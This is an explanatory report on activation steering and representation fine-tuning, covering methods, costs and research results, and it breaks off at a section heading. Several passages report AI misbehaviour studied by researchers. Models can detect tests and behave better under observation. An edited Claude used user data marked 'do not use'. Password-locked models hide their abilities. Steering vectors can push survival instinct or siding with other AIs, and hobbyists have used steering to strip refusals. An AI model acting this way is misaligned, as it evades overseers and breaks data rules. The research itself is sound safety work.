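# Activation steering and representation fine-tuning as ways to raise model performance

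## How a model's activations can be edited, and what counts as a gain

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a related technique that learns the alteration from examples of a task, whereas plain steering usually calculates it just by averaging and subtracting activations. Both grew out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, where researchers first altered activations to find out what they did. Researchers have since used the same edits to raise scores on tests of truthfulness, instruction-following and reasoning. They disagree about what the edits are good for. Some value them mainly as a control tool, some as a way to customise a model with few resources, and others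 argue that a better prompt or ordinary fine-tuning is more effective.

### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis from Tübingen, divides their operation into five steps. First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so "cat" might become 1777. Second, a lookup table turns that number into a long list of numbers, the embedding, which also encodes the token's position in the text. Third, a stack of layers modifies the list. Fourth, a matrix converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Fifth, the program picks a token, perhaps "sleeps", adds it to the text and starts again.

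The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called that token's activation, or hidden state. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model that Braun worked with, has 32 layers, and each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Editing is feasible because each layer adds to the list it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from one token's stream into another's. This is how a pronoun late in a sentence can carry information about a noun near the start. The feedforward part works on each token separately.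 Both parts take their input from the stream through a matrix multiplication and add their output back.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A vector that an engineer adds at layer 13 is therefore available to all later layers. Like a layer's own output, it is one more term in the sum that makes up the stream.

### Why a direction can stand for a concept

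Adding a vector to a model's activations is useful only if some vectors correspond to meaningful features. According to the linear representation hypothesis, they do, because networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with "furriness". If an activation lies far along the furriness direction, the model is representing the input as strongly involving fur at that layer. Cats score high on furriness, pointy ears and many other features, so their activations cluster together. The classic evidence comes from older work on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

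*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have largely refuted the strong version. For example, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that fails can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is meaningful only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature made a large difference in a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations could tell black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "mine" from "yours" with 99%.

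Such a classifier (a probe) shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the output, as steering does. A steering vector that works is therefore modest evidence about the model as well as a tool, though only for the contexts in which someone has tried it.

Researchers can also look for directions without choosing a concept first. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers then try to name each entry by reading the texts on which it is active. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its strength made the model write more about the bridge.

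### The edit

In its simplest form the edit is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Researchers most often compute v as a difference of means. They collect activations on examples that show some property and on examples that lack it, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

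Take an imaginary model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. Two glowing film reviews give (3, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 2). Two sour ones give (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1), so

v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, 0, 1).

The middle number also differed between the glowing and sour reviews in each pair, but the differences went in opposite directions across pairs, so averaging cancelled them. This is why more than one pair is used.

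Suppose a new sour review has h = (1, 2, 0). The edit gives (3, 2, 1) at strength 1 and (7, 2, 3) at strength 3. We can measure how far each point lies along the direction v by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of v and adding the products. The sour examples score 1 and 5, and both glowing ones score 8. The new review starts at 2 and moves to 7 at strength 1, close to the glowing reviews. At strength 3 it reaches 17, more than twice the score of any real example.

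This toy example shows two problems. If the third number tracks formality and the glowing reviews happened to be more formal than the others, the edit also unintentionally makes the text more formal. And at strength 3, the later layers receive an input unlike any in their training, which Braun suggests is one likely reason strong steering produces incoherent text.

Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to continue negative film reviews in a positive vein. The method raised the success rate from 20.0% to 34.9%, but the prose became noticeably worse. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, rose from 18.5 to 29.3.

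Contrastive Activation Addition, developed by Panickssery and colleagues, averages the difference in activations over many pairs of prompts. Braun used 250 multiple-choice questions per vector. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The model processes it twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient one. The difference between the two activations at that letter is one sample of "impatience". Braun also found that the vector steers more reliably when these differences point in similar directions. When they scatter, the average does not describe any single example very well.

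### Four ways to change what a model does

Steering is an alternative to fine-tuning and prompting, which most developers already know. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three with a metaphor in which fine-tuning reshapes a landscape, prompting changes the starting point of a path through it, and steering deflects that path.

| Method | What it changes | Data it needs | Access it needs |
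|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | None, or a few worked examples | Ordinary use of the model; no weights |
| Activation steering | Activations, by a fixed vector | One contrasting pair to a few hundred | Activations while the model runs, so in practice a copy of the weights |
| Representation fine-tuning | Activations, by a small trained function | Task examples with good answers | The weights, to train through them; they stay frozen |
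| Weight fine-tuning, LoRA or full | The weights, through a small add-on or directly | Task examples with good answers, usually most for full fine-tuning | The weights, which it changes |

The last two rows involve training by gradient descent, meaning that a program nudges numbers repeatedly to make the good answers more probable. In full fine-tuning it nudges every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns an addition to it:

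W′ = W + BA

B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as W but is determined by far fewer numbers. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the inner width is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 16.8 million in W.

ReFT trains a function of comparable size but applies it to the activations at chosen layers and token positions. Because the function computes each edit from the activation it receives, the edit can differ between inputs, unlike αv. LoReFT, the main version, confines the edit to a few learned dimensions.

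The categories in the table overlap. A prompt also changes activations, because every later token's residual stream picks up information from it through attention. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues on these grounds that prompting is a kind of activation steering in which the intervention varies from token to token. If so, a constant vector only roughly imitates a prompt, and it would be surprising if it always outperformed prompting.

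### What to compare an edit with

A claim that steering "improves" a model is incomplete until it names the alternative. Three comparisons matter here.

Comparing the edited model with the unedited one shows whether the edit is useful. Comparing it with the unedited model given the best prompt shows whether the edit does anything that prompting could not. A one-line instruction is easy to beat, so an experimenter who tries dozens of layers and strengths for the vector should search as thoroughly for a prompt. Comparing the edit with fine-tuning, such as LoRA, shows whether fine-tuning would have improved the model more with the same examples and similar computing time. The computing time for the edit has to include the search for a layer and a strength, which in Turner and colleagues' work meant a grid search for each use.

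The value of a gain depends on what the method is compared with. Suppose a firm wants a model to classify insurance claims and tests it on 1,000 of them. The unedited model gets 600 right, and adding a steering vector built from 200 labelled claims raises this to 660. A colleague then spends an afternoon adding the firm's rules and five worked examples to the prompt, and the model gets 710 right without the vector. With LoRA, trained on the same 200 claims for about the same money, it gets 780 right. A paper that included only the first two results could accurately report a gain of six percentage points. The firm would still have no reason to use the vector unless it improved results when combined with the new prompt or had another advantage, such as being easy to switch off.

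The order of the tests matches ordinary practice. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, advises developers to try prompting first and to move to adapters such as LoRA if that falls short. But Ostermann and colleagues note that most steering studies compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, for example, did not include a fine-tuned model. Their vector scored higher than a prompted model (34.9% against 24.6%), but the prompted text was much more fluent.

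### New ability or elicitation

Even if a gain holds up in all three comparisons, we still can't tell whether the edit gave the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Bringing out an existing ability is called elicitation.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give a workable definition of a model's capabilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it produces good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit that capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating single French words into English, "imitate a professional translator" is a reasonable prompt, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not.

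Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the definition misses any abilities that light fine-tuning might bring out but no prompt reveals. Turner and colleagues suspect that steering vectors can reach such abilities. In their example, a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have everything it needs to write eloquent mathematics, yet no prompt will produce any, because its training text never combined the two. This report counts bringing out such abilities as elicitation too. Turner and colleagues doubt that activation engineering can teach a new skill.

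Test scores cannot settle which of the two has occurred. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score and that training can raise both. They propose to measure how much the model had to absorb on the way. Let the model predict each training answer before it trains on that answer, and count its surprise in bits. Then

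excess description length = total surprise over n training answers − n × (average surprise of the finished model on new ones).

Two models could both start a set of 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing at random, with a loss of one bit per answer, and both end nearly certain of the correct answers. If one gets there after three questions, its total loss is about 3 bits. If the other needs sixty, its total is about 60 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model's gain looks like elicitation and the second's like teaching.

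Experiments suggest that eliciting an ability can take very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the targeted performance gap, and *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock a large part of an elicited ability. So an edit's small size doesn't rule out a large gain, provided the model already had the ability.

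Steering may not be a good way to bring out a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known hidden ability by training them to answer well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of that ability. *The Elicitation Game* compared several methods in the same kind of test. Fine-tuning was the most effective, worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and activation steering was not effective, even though the ability was certainly present. This result does not rule out steering elsewhere, because an ability that someone has deliberately locked may behave differently from one that is merely dormant.

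## The case that steering is mainly a tool for control

Steering's poor results at recovering locked abilities matter little to researchers who never meant it to raise performance. They edit activations to find out what a representation does and to keep a model's behaviour within limits, and they treat a higher test score as a by-product. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) take this position in a questionnaire on AI risk at the end of *Representation Engineering*. They write that they only nudge the behaviour of a fixed model, so the work is "not improving general capabilities in any broad way". They also report a record score on a truthfulness test, but see no conflict because they think the model already had the right answers and was failing to give them.

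### Testing a representation by changing it

Zou and colleagues study models from the top down, looking for a pattern of activity across a whole layer that goes with a concept such as honesty, rather than tracing individual neurons. They call the first half of the method representation reading. For honesty, they give the model the same true statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record the activations as the model processes each statement, subtract one set from the other, and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction is the reading vector, and 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find it. With the honesty vector, they could identify which instruction the model had received in new examples with over 90% accuracy.

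The second half is representation control, which adds the vector, subtracts it, or removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v / |v|²) v

In the film-review example, h was (1, 2, 0) and v was (2, 0, 1). The formula gives (0.2, 2, −0.4), whose component along v is zero.

Steering can also test the directions researchers use to read a model's representations. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. They tested whether each direction classified new examples correctly, whether adding or subtracting it changed what the model wrote, and whether removing it made the model worse at the task. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, found the direction with the best classification accuracy, but pushing along that direction changed the output very little. A difference of means did well on all three tests.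 Classification accuracy alone would have favored the logistic regression direction, which is perhaps the best argument for treating steering as an experimental instrument.

The method had modest effects when used to restrain behaviour. Zou and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on to move the activations of Llama 2-13B-Chat away from power-seeking and immorality, then had the model play 30 text adventure games. Its power score fell from 105.4 to 99.9 and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, while its average game reward rose from 17.7 to 18.8. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a fixed reading vector raised the 13B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. Accuracy reached 54.0% when they computed a new vector for each input from a truthful and an untruthful version of the prompt, but this took more than three times the computation.

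### A dial for a single behaviour

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied their averaged vectors to seven behaviours that matter to safety researchers. They tried each vector at every layer to find where it had the most effect, then added it at every token after the user's prompt. The table gives their results for Llama 2-13B-Chat. The first three columns of numbers show the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The last two show the average probability it gave to the correct answer on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The unedited model's average on MMLU was 0.63.

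| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | MMLU, subtracted | MMLU, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Preferring a quick reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
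| Sycophancy (agreeing to please) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Six of the seven vectors raised the score for their target behaviour when applied in one direction and lowered it in the other. The sycophancy vector lowered the score in both directions, though on open-ended questions it could make the smaller 7B model praise an all-dessert diet.

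In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, steering against hallucination and sycophancy, as a safety team would want to do, lowered the model's MMLU score. Subtracting the hallucination vector cut the score from 0.63 to 0.57, and subtracting the sycophancy vector cut it to 0.58. Each question had only two options, so guessing would score 0.5, and the drop to 0.57 erased nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that steering does not significantly affect general ability.

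Panickssery and colleagues also suggested using their steering vectors to provoke bad behaviour. If slight steering produces the behaviour, it may also occur in real use. If no amount of steering produces it, that is better evidence of safety than failing to find a prompt that does. Later researchers have used steering this way. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), for example, adds a sycophancy vector at increasing strengths to test a defence against sycophancy.

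### Editing only when the input calls for it

A fixed vector pushes every input, including those that need no push. Conditional steering adds a check. One version, CAST, compares the input's activations with a stored direction and steers only if the similarity passes a threshold. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace this on-off switch with a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. With a simple added vector, the edit becomes

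h′ = h + g(h)αv

where g(h) lies between 0 and 1. To build the gate against toxic language, they take 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, average each sentence's activations at a given layer, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's estimate of the probability that an activation is toxic serves as g. A token with a g of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the push, and one with a g of 0.9 gets nearly all of it.

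They then tested the models on prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition cut toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate cut it to 9.8%. MMLU accuracy was about 73% with or without the gate, compared with 74.2% for the unedited model. The gate therefore allowed stronger steering with about the same loss of ability.

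Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their method beats earlier conditional ones, but on this model the margin depends on which steering method the gate controls. CAST reached 11.1% with no loss on MMLU, while the gated versions of two other steering methods only got to 12.8% and 13.8%.

Their demonstration with bananas shows the benefit of the gate. They steered a model away from the subject of bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man and his two sons. With ungated steering, the model continued with text about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. With the gate, it kept writing about the old man, even at twice the steering strength. But the gate only controls when an edit is applied and doesn't improve a crude edit. When the opening was about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file".

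### Steering during training

In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make one. The model answers the same questions under two sets of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. A second model judges the answers, and researchers discard the unsuitable ones. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations for answers that show the trait and for those that do not.

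Engineers can subtract such a vector while the model runs. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which Chen and Arditi call preventative steering. Suppose the training data contains flattering answers. Adding the sycophancy vector already makes those answers probable, so gradient descent changes the weights less to produce them. Ideally, the model no longer flatters once the engineers remove the vector.

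In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each model on data full of sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the training raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. At strength 3, sycophancy ended at 27.9% on Llama, 59.8% on the smaller Qwen and 76.4% on the larger. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more on all three, so prevention was partial at best. General ability changed little, with MMLU accuracy varying by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths.

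The vectors also had a surprising effect on how the models handled harmful requests. The hallucination vector cut the smaller Qwen's compliance with requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than it made to hallucination. Tang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the model less likely to refuse and that steering counteracted this. That would make sense if the vector reduces how much training changes the model overall. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On the larger Qwen, compliance fell from 67% to 61% on one benchmark and rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller shifts may be noise. Even so, a developer who checked only the trait and MMLU would have missed these changes in compliance.

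### Steering in pre-release audits

When developers test a new model, it may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. While Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's internal features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Telling the model that a scenario is real might only make it more suspicious. Anthropic's researchers instead suppressed the features directly. They also suppressed steering vectors made from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario was fictional or that it was real, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

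Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that suppressing some of the model's internal representations made it remark less often that it was being tested. Misconduct increased when some representations were suppressed but not others. In one scenario, Claude had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "do not use". The unedited model left out all 4.1 million samples. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and admitted that it was breaking the policy. The strongest effects were well outside the range produced by disturbing random features with equal strength. But the edited model never behaved worse overall than the older Claude Sonnet 4.

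Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might represent good conduct as well as recognition of tests, in which case suppressing them would damage both. It considers this unlikely because the contrasting statements did not mention good or bad behaviour. In the unedited model, the features also predicted misconduct only weakly, so they explain little of why it behaves well in one trial and badly in another.

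Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card as finding modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be easier to misuse in the real world than the tests suggest, or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse anywhere. These have opposite implications for safety, and thezvi says it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. The question still matters in practice because Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use.

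### The same dial for any goal

The mathematics of steering does not limit it to safety work. The edit that showed Anthropic how Claude behaves when it does not suspect a test also made Claude more willing to misuse private data. Panickssery and colleagues warn that people could steer models towards harmful or biased text, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues call this dual use inherent to steering. Hobbyists have already used it to remove refusals. Businesses can use steering too, and a firm that wants a more accurate assistant would do so specifically to raise its score.

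Defenders of the control view can reply that their uses require a different standard of evidence. A customer only needs to see that the edited model does better on their own cases, but an auditor needs to know why the behaviour changed, because steering hard enough in any direction can break a model and make it misbehave. Anthropic therefore compared its directions with random ones, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, includes ten random vectors at the same strength. Anyone using steering as a safeguard also needs it to leave other behaviour unchanged.

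Much of the existing work falls short of this standard. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports that ready-made vectors for a critical persona reduce sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose, so a vector can work without being the model's own representation of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that the observations do not determine a unique vector. Tang and colleagues' results on refusal show how far an edit's effects can spread beyond its target, and Braun notes that steering does nothing or backfires on some inputs. These faults are more serious in a safeguard, which has to work every time, than in an audit, where a developer can learn something useful from one well-controlled failure.

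## The case that steering is a cheap way to customise models

A business that wants its assistant to sound friendlier mostly cares what the edit costs and whether customers like the result, so it can accept an edit that sometimes does nothing or that works for reasons nobody understands. Advocates of steering for such uses argue that models have abilities that prompts do not reliably bring out, and that changing the activations can bring them out with few examples, little storage and an adjustable strength. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that editing representations may give more effective and flexible control than changing inputs or fine-tuning, and need less data.

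### Abilities that prompts miss

The argument about hidden abilities comes from the 2025 rewrite of Turner, Thiergart and colleagues' *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (2023), the paper that introduced Activation Addition. Asking a model to think step by step greatly raises its scores on many tests, and showing it correct answers to similar questions can do the same. Neither method gives the model information about the question at hand or changes its weights, so the model was already able to score higher with the right prompt. Turner and colleagues infer that models probably have other abilities that nobody knows how to bring out, and they call this gap an elicitation overhang.

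They focus on activations because an edit can move an activation to a point that no text, and therefore no prompt, can produce. Their example of eloquent mathematics is based on this idea.

The argument makes an overhang plausible, but both of its examples are prompts, so they support searching longer for prompts at least as much as they support steering. Turner and colleagues did not test eloquent mathematics, and they acknowledge that they have not examined how the method affects reasoning. The gap in step-by-step reasoning has also narrowed, since developers now train many models to reason this way without being asked. In *The Elicitation Game*, steering failed to recover the locked abilities.

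### One pair of prompts

Activation Addition is one of the simplest steering methods. The user needs only a contrasting pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", with the shorter one padded with spaces to the same number of tokens. The program subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, which gives one vector for each token position. It multiplies these vectors by a strength c and adds them at the same layer to the activations of the first few tokens of the user's real prompt. The model then runs as usual, and the edit affects later tokens only through attention.

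*Activation Addition* (2023) reports finding most of its example pairs in minutes. Its main test model was GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, over 90% of the model's continuations of a neutral sentence mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. The edit barely affected how well the model filled gaps in nearly 30,000 factual sentences.

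The same text also describes failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the model as hostile as before. A wedding vector produced broken sentences at strength 100, far above the typical range of 3 to 15. A vector made from the rule "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH" also produced gibberish. These examples suggest that a pair of prompts can set a topic or mood more easily than it can set a rule.

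Turner and colleagues made more modest claims over time. In 2023 they wrote that their steering method preserves overall performance, and speculated that it could change properties of a model that prompting and fine-tuning cannot. At first it also seemed to beat its rivals at reducing toxicity and one kind of sentiment control. By 2025 stronger methods had appeared, and Turner and colleagues state in their new abstract that theirs does not match the best. They still say it is effective and needs few resources, but concede that prompting is more flexible and needs even fewer.

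### What a vector costs

Take a model the size of Llama 2-7B, with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. At 16-bit precision each number takes 2 bytes, so one steering vector takes

4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB.

A different vector for every layer takes 32 times as much, 262,144 bytes or about 262 KB.

A LoRA adapter with an inner width of 8 needs 65,536 numbers for each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it changes. A common setup changes two such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, which takes 4,194,304 numbers, or 8.4 MB. That is 1,024 times the size of one steering vector, but an adapter with an inner width of 1 that changes a single matrix would take only 16 KB.

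| Method | Stored file | Extra work on each request |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 8 KB | 4,096 additions per edited token |
| A vector for each of 32 layers | 262 KB | 131,072 additions per edited token |
| LoRA adapter as above | 8.4 MB | None if merged into the weights; otherwise about 4.2 million multiplications per token |
| Prompt of 500 tokens | About 2 KB of text | 500 more tokens to process |
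| Fully fine-tuned copy | About 14 GB | None |

The prompt is the smallest file in the table, but it can require the most computation to run. Processing one token takes this model roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations, about two for each weight, so 500 tokens of instructions take 7 trillion. A service with 10,000 requests a day would process 5 million tokens of the same instructions. Adding a vector at all 32 layers increases the computation per token by about 0.001%.

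Caching removes much of this advantage. A server can save the intermediate results that attention needs from a prompt (the keys and values) and reuse them for every request that begins with the same text. On this model, the keys and values take about half a megabyte per token, or 262 MB for the whole prompt. Steering saves little if all customers share the prompt, because the server computes these results only once. If each customer has a different prompt, the server has to store 262 MB for each of them or repeat the computation.

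A steering vector takes less storage than an adapter and less computation than a prompt. However, an adapter merged into the model's weights adds no computation when the model runs, and a prompt takes up less disk space than a vector.

Turner and colleagues also timed their edit, as described in the forum post *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*. They ran each model 100 times on batches of random tokens, with ten random seeds, and tested models of 124 million to 2.7 billion weights. They found that as model size increased, the overhead as a share of total running time stayed roughly level in one family of models and fell in the other.

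Searching for settings probably takes more work than making the edit. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20. Trying every whole number in those ranges would mean 19 × 18 = 342 combinations, and testing each on 50 prompts would mean generating and judging 17,100 answers. A coarser search takes much less work, and they also found that settings that worked for one vector often worked for others on the same model.

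### A different edit for each user

Steering is well suited to customising one model for many users. A server usually processes several requests together, with each request's activations in separate rows of a large table. It can add a different vector to each customer's rows, so twenty customers can each get their own edit from one copy of the weights in a single pass. The server can turn off an edit by skipping the addition.

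*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) applies steering to writing style. Its method, StyleVector, starts with texts that a user has already written, such as replies to emails. A model then writes a generic reply to each of the same emails. Since the user's reply and the model's have similar content, the difference between their activations should mostly reflect style, and StyleVector combines these differences into a single vector for that user. This requires no training and two forward passes for each past text, though that count presumably excludes generating the generic replies, which takes a pass for every token.

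A service with 200,000 customers could store a vector for each in 1.6 GB, which fits on one graphics card alongside the model. Adapters of the size above would take 1.7 TB. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) groups examples into clusters and stores a vector for each cluster, which suggests that one average can be too crude for personal style. Even ten vectors per customer would take only 82 KB.

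Steering requires access to the model's activations, so customers who use a commercial model over the internet depend on the provider to add a vector for them.

### How few examples are enough

Hao et al. (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that adding examples brought diminishing returns at around 80. We would expect a similar pattern if the difference within each pair of examples varies randomly around the right direction, because the error in the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Going from one pair to 80 cuts the error by a factor of about nine, but adding another 80 cuts the remaining error by only 29%.

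More examples do not remove a bias that all the pairs share, such as the difference in formality between the glowing and sour film reviews. This may partly explain why Hao et al. found steering reliable only on inputs similar to those that produced the vector. A firm that builds a politeness vector from billing questions should therefore also test it on complaints. Beyond the 80 examples, more are needed to choose a layer and a strength and to look for side effects.

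Like steering, fine-tuning can work with little data. A single demonstration was often enough to unlock Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

### Several edits at once

Combining two edits is easy to write down:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

Whether the effects of two steering vectors stay separate depends partly on the angle between the vectors. Suppose the film-review vector is v₁ = (2, 0, 1) and a vector for formality is v₂ = (0, 3, 2). Adding v₁ raises an activation's score along v₁ by 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 5. Adding v₂ raises the same score by 2×0 + 0×3 + 1×2 = 2. Making the text more formal would therefore also push it towards praise, 40% as strongly as the film-review vector does.

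An engineer can remove this overlap by subtracting 0.4v₁ from v₂, which leaves (−0.8, 3, 1.6). Adding this new vector does not change the score along v₁ at that layer. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the two edits can still interfere there.

*Activation Addition* gives mostly indirect evidence that edits can be combined. Each of its examples mixes activations from three prompts, the contrasting pair and the user's own, and the model surprisingly still writes sensible text. This shows that one edit can work alongside an ordinary prompt, but not that a customer can combine separate edits for tone, reading level and house style. Other researchers have since found combinations that fail.

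### Low cost and good results

Steering may produce worse output than its rivals even if the cost estimates above are right. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, Turner and colleagues used Activation Addition to cut the average toxicity score of Llama-3-8B from 0.127 to 0.101, a 20% reduction. The best rival, which combines the predictions of several models with a classifier, cut it by 29%. It also kept perplexity at 16.1, close to the original 16.0, whereas Activation Addition raised it to 20.4. On posts from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board, Activation Addition reduced toxicity by only 6%, compared with 37% for the best rival, and raised perplexity from 19.3 to 48.0. The rival needs several trained models, so a user with limited resources might still choose Activation Addition for the first task, but there seems to be little reason to choose it for the second.

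In one narrow test, Turner and colleagues found that a "weddings" vector did better than placing the word "weddings" before each sentence. Both made sentences about weddings easier for GPT-2-XL to predict, lowering perplexity to 0.875 of its normal level with the vector and 0.890 with the word. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged at 0.994, while the word raised it to 1.132. This is good evidence that the vector does something other than insert a word. The test doesn't show much about how vectors compare with competent prompting, since nobody would write a prompt that way.

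Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports that many of the models in its experiments did not improve with steering and that some got worse. A firm can only find out whether steering helps its model by trying it, and it pays for the search even if steering doesn't help.

Saving storage matters more when someone needs many versions of a model. An insurer with a single task gains nothing useful from storing 8 KB instead of 8.4 MB, but would benefit a lot from classifying a few more claims correctly. A letter-writing service with 200,000 customers might reasonably accept a weaker imitation of each customer's voice if it couldn't keep 200,000 adapters ready for use. It would still need to check that the steering vector imitates the customer better than a two-line description in the prompt, which would take up even less space.

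## The case that simpler methods work better

Researchers who have compared steering against prompting and fine-tuning on the same task have mostly found that steering does worse, which is unsurprising if a constant vector only roughly imitates a prompt. Sceptics add that steering works for some concepts and not others, and that stronger edits damage abilities the user wanted to keep.

### Twelve methods on one test

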